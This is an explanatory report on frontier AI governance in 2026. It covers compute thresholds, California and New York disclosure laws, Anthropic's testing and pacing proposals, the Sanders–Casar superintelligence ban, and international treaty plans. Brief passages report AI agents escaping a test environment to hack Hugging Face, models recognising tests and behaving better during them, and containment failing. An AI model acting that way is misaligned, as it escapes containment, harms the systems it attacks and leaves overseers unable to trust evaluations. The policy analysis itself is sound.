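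Yglesias also answers a reader who fears that slowing AI would burst a bubble and wreck the economy. Data-centre construction accounts for a large share of recent American growth, but he thinks it is a mistake to estimate the loss by subtracting that share, because the workers, materials and money would not otherwise sit idle. His argument is convincing over several years, but a sudden halt could still cause a recession before those resources were put to other uses. A limit that governments announced in advance and tightened gradually would therefore do less economic damage.

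## National rules on testing, auditing and the pace of development

National rules for frontier AI range from making companies publish their safety plans to limiting how fast they may improve their models. A working rule has to specify which companies it covers, who checks them, what the checker measures and what happens to those that fail. Most proposals from 2026 are precise about which companies they cover but much vaguer about what counts as failing.

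### Which models a rule covers

A regulator has to decide which developers to inspect before their new models exist, when there is nothing to test. Developers do know how much training compute they plan to use, so most laws and proposals start there. As a formula, the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token is

C = 6ND

where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for any one token, since many models switch on only part of their network at a time. A model with 10¹² active parameters and 5 × 10¹³ training tokens uses 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is three times California's threshold of 10²⁶ and 30 times the 10²⁵ in both the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's proposal for a US federal law.

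A training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would occupy 100,000 chips for about 87 days, and an auditor could compare that usage with the company's chip purchases and electricity bills.

But training compute is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, one that initially took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁶ after one year, about 10²⁵ after three and less than 4 × 10²⁴ after four, well below all of these thresholds.

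A limit on training compute also leaves out the computing power people use after training. A model that solves a certain hacking problem once in 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once if it gets 300 independent attempts and a program that recognises success. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. For a model with a trillion active parameters, 300 attempts of a million tokens each would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or one 500,000th of the training compute. A developer can also distil a large model into a small one whose own training run stays under the limit.

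Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but that would bring in more small developers. Anthropic's June framework therefore also considers the developer's size, covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. This exempts universities and start-ups, but it would also miss a small company that had used distillation to make a dangerous model.

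A compute threshold is therefore useful for deciding whom to inspect, but it is not a reliable test of whether a model is safe. Courts may confuse these two uses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for risk even under existing law.

### Publishing safety plans

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. As a commenter on the AI Futures Project's site points out, they must also send the state quarterly summaries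 of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass both laws, as well as SB 315 in Illinois. He thought at the time that nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and that disclosure would supply evidence for better laws later.

Under these laws, companies do most of the measuring. A developer that publishes a weak safety framework and follows it has complied, and state officials can't use the disclosure rules to block a model they think is too dangerous. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the cost of a $2 billion training run. Disclosure can still shame a company into doing better, and it gives whistleblowers a public promise to compare with what they see at work. But it works only if the published account is accurate,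 and Anthropic's public risk report in August was more reassuring than the private version about the acceleration of its research.

### Testing with the power to block

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted the US to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer above the thresholds would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The developer would publish a summary of the results, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of them. If a model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, the government could block or deter its deployment. Fines would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

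Amodei would let either a government agency or licensed private organisations do the testing. Private evaluators might expand faster, but they have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage bonds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

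The institute also criticises a proposed framework that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. If five developers each released a model every two months, and each evaluation kept one team busy for six weeks, CAISI would need four teams to keep up. With fewer, some models would be released before testing was finished. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, about 4% of the price of that $2 billion training run.

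A check at release would not cover unreleased models like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, so by November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well. Such a block is harder to enforce than one on public releases, because only people inside a company can see how it uses its own models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators would observe AI companies from the inside. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators since September, and he wants the law to require every frontier company to admit them.

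METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best example of what this access can achieve, although Anthropic could redact what METR published. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's site point out that such access is voluntary, so a company can cooperate while the findings don't harm it, then restrict access once an audit would constrain its training. One commenter contrasts AI auditors with bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced.

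A law could give AI evaluators the same right. It would also have to specify who may see evidence that a company wants to keep from its competitors. The simplest answer is to give the regulator everything and the public a redacted version. Amodei proposes something similar for risk assessments, with the sensitive details going to evaluators or regulators. Evaluators can't stop anything, so their findings will change little unless a regulator has the power and staff to act on them.

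### Limits on computing power for research

Tests and audits slow a company down only when they find something wrong. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed rules that would slow development directly. They described four options, starting with the simplest:

1. A temporary pause. Companies would stop improving their models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to run existing models for customers.
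2. Quotas for computing power. For example, a company would have to devote at least 70% to customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes.
3. An age limit on the models that do AI research, perhaps nine months from the end of training.
4. A limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would set a maximum.

Under the quotas, a company with a million chips would have to use at least 700,000 for customers and 250,000 for published safety work, which leaves at most 50,000 for everything else. If it had been using 500,000 for research, its research computing would fall tenfold. With λ at 0.5 in the growth equation for AI research, progress would slow to about a third of its former speed (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

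Auditors would check that a company had published all the code and results from work done under its safety quota, with limited exceptions. They would not have to decide what counts as safety research, which companies could keep disputing. A company that secretly used its safety quota to build a better model would have to give its rivals the method. The drawback is that some safety research also makes models more capable, and every competitor in the world could read it. Companies might also disguise research as sales by renting chips to a friendly customer, so auditors would have to check the customers too. The government would measure the models' capabilities and adjust the quotas to allow for better algorithms.

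A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site warns that under the age limit, capabilities would build up without feedback from real use, so developers would learn less about alignment. It is also unclear when training ends if a company keeps updating the same model.

Lifland and colleagues consider the limit on risk the best option in principle, because it would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient method. But nobody can measure a small risk of extinction precisely. Their example limit of 1% a month is also much less strict than it sounds, because it allows a yearly risk of 11% for one company (1 − 0.99¹²) and about 45% for five companies with independent risks.

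IFP prefers a conditional approach. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks. It would encourage a company to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely only after the company crossed one of those thresholds. Under this approach, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The proposal should appeal to people who doubt that the danger is close, since the government would not intervene if they were right. However, companies and evaluators may disagree about when a company has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic and METR did over the models of July 2026.

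A single pause is hard to time, because a government that acts too early uses up the pause when it is least useful. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof recommends measures that a regulator can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

### Amodei's five principles and their critics

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises them:

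1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test frontier models, and the government can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Further rules moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

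The speed limit could take the form of a waiting period. A company that finished a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Older models and human researchers could keep working in the meantime, and evaluators would have time to examine the new model before it influenced its successor. Amodei doesn't want to forbid all use of AI in AI research, because companies have used it for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data.

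A company might try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" better than the last. An auditor would also have to work out which of millions of internal requests to a model helped build the next one. Both problems seem manageable if the law sets a cumulative limit on improvement and evaluators can see the company's logs.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed its next training run from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time the waiting periods would gain:

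| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, and the uncertainty is wide. The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the same model, delaying one training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the actual postponement would be slightly longer.

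If these estimates are even roughly right, Amodei's 90-day waiting period is far too short for his purpose. In September he hoped for an extra year or two of alignment work, but the wait would provide only a few months. The rest would have to come from a much longer wait or from the industry-wide limit on progress, which is the vaguest of his five principles.

To limit the pace of development, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers capping the computing power companies use for AI research. The cap looks more practical for now, because auditors can already count chips, but nobody can reliably show that safety has kept up with capability.

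Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and he agrees that the government should be able to block models. But he doubts that anyone is only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. He expects it to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks national rules will probably be insufficient without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei still rejects a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the safety standards that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

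The two sides could still support the same first law. If Amodei is right, that law might be nearly enough, and if Lifland is right, it would give companies and inspectors practice with methods that a treaty would need. They would disagree about how far the agency could extend the waiting period and who would decide.

### What binds companies today

Few of these ideas are law. The White House accord of 29 September, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, is voluntary. Mascellino describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor checks them again. An independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

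This is a sensible way to run a company, but the auditor reports to the board and the accord gives no regulator any power, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking any law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), but he did not say who would sit on it.

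European law is much stronger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

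The Act mainly concerns models on the European market and exempts much of the research and testing that companies do before release, so it is weakest at the stage where the July incident began. The Commission also can't directly stop an American company from training a model in Texas, although the threat of losing European customers gives it some influence.

In Congress, members of both parties have drafted stronger rules but passed none. A House draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state laws for three years, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state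 AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks had stalled by the end of the month. A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

One national rule would be easier for companies to follow than 50 state rules. But a weak federal law that overrode the states could leave people less protected than they are now. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

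Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might now be willing to cooperate. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

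Lifland and colleagues claim that the government could require pacing immediately, with almost no preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site objects that no existing law mentions training runs or caps on capability. He expects a new law to take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, partly because agencies often need 12 to 24 months to write one. Another commenter replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The delay would depend heavily on the kind of rule. Congress could write a fixed waiting period into the law, but a rule based on "unacceptable risk" would first need an agency to define the term.

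### Objections to national rules

The biggest drawback of these rules is delay, both for companies and for patients and other users. A waiting period causes less delay than a check at release, since the company can sell the new model while it waits to use it for research. IFP recommends rules that would have few drawbacks even if automated AI research turns out to be harmless. It also warns that without careful preparation, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

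Regulators may also know too little to make good decisions. Amodei acknowledges this objection, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, and adds the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. Even a fairly good test can make many mistakes when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 5 models in every 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 4 of them but also fails a tenth of the safe ones. The regulator would block 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones, and let one dangerous model through. If dangerous models recognised tests and behaved better during them, more would get through.

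Errors like these are a reason to give developers a right of appeal and to retest a model before blocking it for long. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still rather have the government make those judgments than the companies, which profit from going ahead. Embedded evaluators would help, because a regulator would not have to rely on test scores alone.

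Critics also fear that rules will crush smaller companies. Revenue and spending thresholds largely prevent this, although a company that has just crossed one would face the same duties as a company ten times its size. Legislators could phase the duties in. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) supports regulating AI through computing power but warns that badly designed rules could harm privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power.

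Open-weight models are harder to accommodate. Users can remove their refusals, so a realistic test would examine a model without its safeguards, and one that passed behind a company's filters might fail. Supporters of open models could fairly call this requirement a ban on publishing the most capable ones. A regulator could soften it by letting developers offer a model on their own servers first and publish the weights later, once defenders had fixed the flaws it could exploit. This delay works better against hacking than against biological weapons. One country's rule also can't stop a developer abroad from publishing weights.

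## Proposed laws to ban superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would forbid building it, however carefully a company did so, whereas pacing rules would let companies keep building more capable AI as long as they went slowly enough and passed enough checks. By September 2026, legislators in Washington and London had proposed such bans. These laws are hard to draft because nobody has built a superintelligence yet, and the law has to describe one clearly enough for a court to convict someone of building it.

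### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence anywhere in the US. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that a system would count as superintelligence under either of two definitions:

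- It beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.
- It could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The first definition covers less capable systems than "superintelligence" usually does, and it doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. Suppose a model outperforms the average adult at 80 out of 100 kinds of task but a skilled professional at only 30. The model would be illegal if "human" means an average adult, but not if it means a professional.

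The second definition is closer to what critics fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. A regulator would have to infer the ability from simulations, and some models can already detect when they are being tested.

The sponsors first proposed a broader ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have banned AGI and arguably some models already on sale.

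The bill also bans systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Stan mentions a third, a system's ability to change its own functions.

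The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a fairly low threshold by 2026 standards. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The pause would therefore cover many more companies than the handful at the frontier.

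During the pause, the government would set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it.

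### How the pause and the ban could end

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This gives whoever controls the department's budget and appointments a lot of power over how long it lasts. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

The ban on superintelligence has no end date, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it. If the ban on precursor traits also outlasted the pause, a charter might be of little use to a frontier company, because its best models could still be illegal.

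Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it had not become law by December 2026. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if a Democratic Congress passed it, the president could veto it.

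### Whether the ban covers models already in use

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw existing AI. His evidence includes the sponsors' own press release, which stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Applying three of the traits to things models already do gives mixed results:

| What models already do | Trait | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
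|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours | Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Legal, because people still choose the experiments | Banned, because the agents automate part of the work |
| OpenAI's agents escape a test and break into Hugging Face | Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Banned in that test, but legal behind ChatGPT's safeguards | Banned everywhere, because the model has the ability |
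| A coding agent rewrites one of its own tools | Changing its own functions | Legal, because the model's weights stay the same | Banned, because the agent can now do something new |

The first case depends on whether "automate" refers to the whole research process or any part of it. No company had automated the whole process by December 2026. But if any part is enough, the trait would cover a program that restarts a crashed training run, which hardly anyone considers dangerous. "Greatly accelerate" is also unclear, because a jury could reasonably decide either way on whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly".

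The hacking case is harder for the companies to rebut. GPT-5.6 Sol was on public sale when it took part in the July attack. OpenAI could argue that the relevant "system" is the whole product, including the safeguards that make such attacks much rarer. A prosecutor could reply that someone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards.

Sanders and Casar would probably answer that they mean to cover today's frontier models. They want an immediate pause, and they cited these abilities in their press release as reasons for the bill. They could also argue that the new department would settle the details, as other agencies do when Congress regulates something technical. If the threshold were precise, companies could build models that stayed just below it.

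These replies defend the pause better than the criminal penalties. A company can tell beforehand whether a training run will use 10²⁵ operations, but the penalties depend on whether a model "could lead to" superintelligence, which an engineer cannot tell. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what is forbidden. The recklessness standard would protect someone who had no reason to suspect a problem, but that would cover few people at a frontier company, since almost everyone there has read the warnings.

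The sponsors could fix much of this by having the department publish specific tests and making it a crime to continue after a model failed one. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defined superintelligence more strictly, as a system that combines long-term autonomy, human-level performance in most tasks and a potential to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Requiring all three excludes many harmless systems, but it also means the definition applies later. That bill relied on fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

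### Casar's narrower bill

On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He later told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" covering only RSI would be "a really important priority" in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term only once and never defines it.

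The narrower bill's effect would depend on how it defined the research it banned. If the definition covered only AI research done with no human help, as Anthropic's does, a company could avoid the ban by having one employee approve each design, even if AI did practically everything else. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would be too broad, because it would forbid even routine jobs.

A workable law would probably have to limit something auditors can measure, such as the share of research that AI leads. A 50% cap would have been nearly double Claude's estimated share at Anthropic in August, though auditors would need a more independent measure than Anthropic's. Lifland and colleagues have proposed an age limit on the models used for research, which would be easier to check because auditors would need only a date.

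### The 2025 statement and the British bill

The statement published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 is much less detailed than the American bill. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement's central demand, a prohibition lasting until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

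The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so its prohibition would not cover many systems that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban. The prohibition is also less permanent, because the statement sets conditions for lifting it. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or the public approved. That is acceptable in a petition, which only has to show that many people share a goal. A law would need to name a body to decide and explain how to measure public support, perhaps through a vote in the legislature.

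In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a bill to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, roughly one in twenty members of the two houses, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It was still exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. British governments control most of the parliamentary timetable, so a bill like Sobel's is unlikely to pass without their support.

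The government's own policy applies at a later stage. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Lord Wood wrote that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". A medical regulator, for example, can control how hospitals use a model. But this approach does little about a model that causes harm during training or testing, before it has any customers. A British ban on development could have real effects because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

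Sobel doesn't see a ban as a substitute for ordinary regulation. He chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In October the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks to address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

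### Why some campaigners prefer a ban to pacing

When Sanders introduced his bill, he compared AI companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who "don't just ease up on the gas pedal". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that a company moving more slowly towards superintelligence may still take a fatal step, because nobody can say in advance which step will be the dangerous one.

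Suppose there are ten more steps to superintelligence, and each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), whether the steps take two years or ten. Slowing down helps only if developers use the extra time to make each step safer. If they halve the risk of each step, the total falls to about 22%, which is still far too high. A ban that stopped development before the first step would avoid the risk, as long as everyone obeyed it.

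Supporters of pacing can reply that the risk of a step isn't fixed, because researchers learn from each model and evaluators might spot a dangerous one before a company uses it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well tests work. Stopping at the first bad result is better than stopping now if tests usually give a warning, but they may give none if a model can hide its abilities or intentions until it is too late.

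Miotti's argument also makes a ban hard to draft, because if nobody knows which step is dangerous, legislators cannot know where to draw the legal line. A ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late, since the dangerous system could be a slightly weaker one. Legislators can leave a safety margin by also banning precursors, but the Sanders–Casar bill does this and as a result covers systems people already use. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Miotti co-wrote, similarly proposes a 20-year prohibition on superintelligence, along with bans on AI that improves other AI at machine speed and on AI that can break out of its environment.

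### Objections to a ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, thinks the Sanders–Casar bill goes too far (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He accepts that the US may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and that it certainly needs an AI agency. He objects to making a ban permanent and to one country imposing it alone. He was responding to the announcement on 3 September. The sponsors later narrowed their definition of superintelligence but kept the ban permanent. They could answer much of his criticism by adopting the 2025 statement's conditions for lifting a ban.

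A ban in one country could also drive research abroad. A training run just above 10²⁵ operations would be easy to move, because many countries have enough chips for it. Frontier training would be much harder to move while the US has most of the world's AI computing power and controls exports of the best chips. The bill's prohibition on funding might discourage American investors from paying for the same work elsewhere. The sponsors recognise that a national law isn't enough. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the bill would direct the US to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

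Opponents also point to the benefits people would lose. Charles Jones's high figures for acceptable risk come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. That comparison is unfair to a short pause, but it is much closer to what a permanent ban would mean. However, a ban on superintelligence alone would leave people with weaker AI, which might provide many of the same medical advances. People would lose more if the precursor traits were read broadly, because the ban would then cover hacking skills that also help defenders find flaws in their own software.

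A ban would be easiest to enforce against large companies, because they need enormous data centres and their executives have a lot to lose from a prison sentence. It would be much harder to enforce against people who already have a model's weights, since copies can be anywhere. If a published model turned out to have a banned trait, everyone who had downloaded it could be guilty of possession, and the police could not find most of them. Sanders's data-centre bill would avoid this problem by stopping construction of new AI data centres, which are hard to hide, but it would also stop those meant for harmless uses.

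A criminal ban could make companies less careful about testing. A test that reveals a precursor trait also produces evidence of a crime, so a company's lawyers might advise it not to test. Prosecutors could treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, but they would have to prove the ignorance was deliberate. A law could reduce the problem by requiring the tests and protecting companies that promptly report a banned trait and shut the model down.

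## International agreements and checks on compliance

A law in one country can't stop companies in another, so most people who want strict limits on AI also want an international agreement. Governments would have to agree on what to forbid and how to check each other's compliance. MIRI has drafted an agreement that would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project proposes letting development continue slowly while the US and China inspect each other's data centres.

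### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles, with numerical limits that it describes as best guesses. The US and China would lead a coalition open to every country. These two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips, approve training runs and adjust the limits as algorithms improve.

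Article IV limits training compute:

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ | Banned |
| Any run below those limits | Above 10²² | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Any run | Below 10²² | Free |

The ban on new models would start at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and the Sanders–Casar bill. It would cover any new model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that were already above the limit in mid-2025. The technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

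A company planning a training run in the middle band would have to show the inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and agree in writing before the run could start. A start-up in either country would therefore need the other country's permission to train a fairly small model.

Article V would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together sold for about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a registered facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could break the main limit only very slowly.

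That holds only while algorithms stay roughly as they are. The computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continues for five more years, 16 chips could do what takes nearly 3,900 now (16 × 3⁵). Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

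Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that without such restrictions governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Their reasoning is sound if the halt has to last for decades. For a halt of two or three years, lowering the compute limits might be enough, and governments could avoid policing what scientists study.

Article XII allows members to act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not their country has joined. Members would normally begin with sanctions. If those failed, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, provided they announced what they were targeting and when they would stop. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. Members would promise not to retaliate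 for such an attack, but that promise would not bind a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement.

A member could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It is hard to imagine the US or China doing that after deciding that membership no longer served its interests.

### AI 2040 Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its plan in July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. It takes the form of a story about the years to 2040, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction" in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describe the main steps:

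1. The US and China declare where their AI chips are and temporarily stop training new models.
2. They move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.
3. In the early 2030s, companies resume training under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. Companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but they keep the weights secret.
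4. In the mid-2030s, development stops at about the level of the most brilliant people. These AI systems spend years working on alignment inside sealed data centres.
5. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are aligned, they let them build superintelligence.

This is slow only compared with an uncontrolled race. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

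The AI Futures Project doubts that a complete halt would last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. Plan A is meant to finish the alignment work before the agreement collapses.

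The group still regards a long halt, which it calls Plan S, as a serious option that might even be better than Plan A. The choice depends on how long the agreement would last and whether more capable AI would help with safety early on. Plan A makes little sense if alignment would take thirty years even with the help of highly capable AI. It also relies on containing that AI in sealed data centres. These would be far more secure than OpenAI's test environment, but in July 2026 OpenAI failed to contain much weaker systems there.

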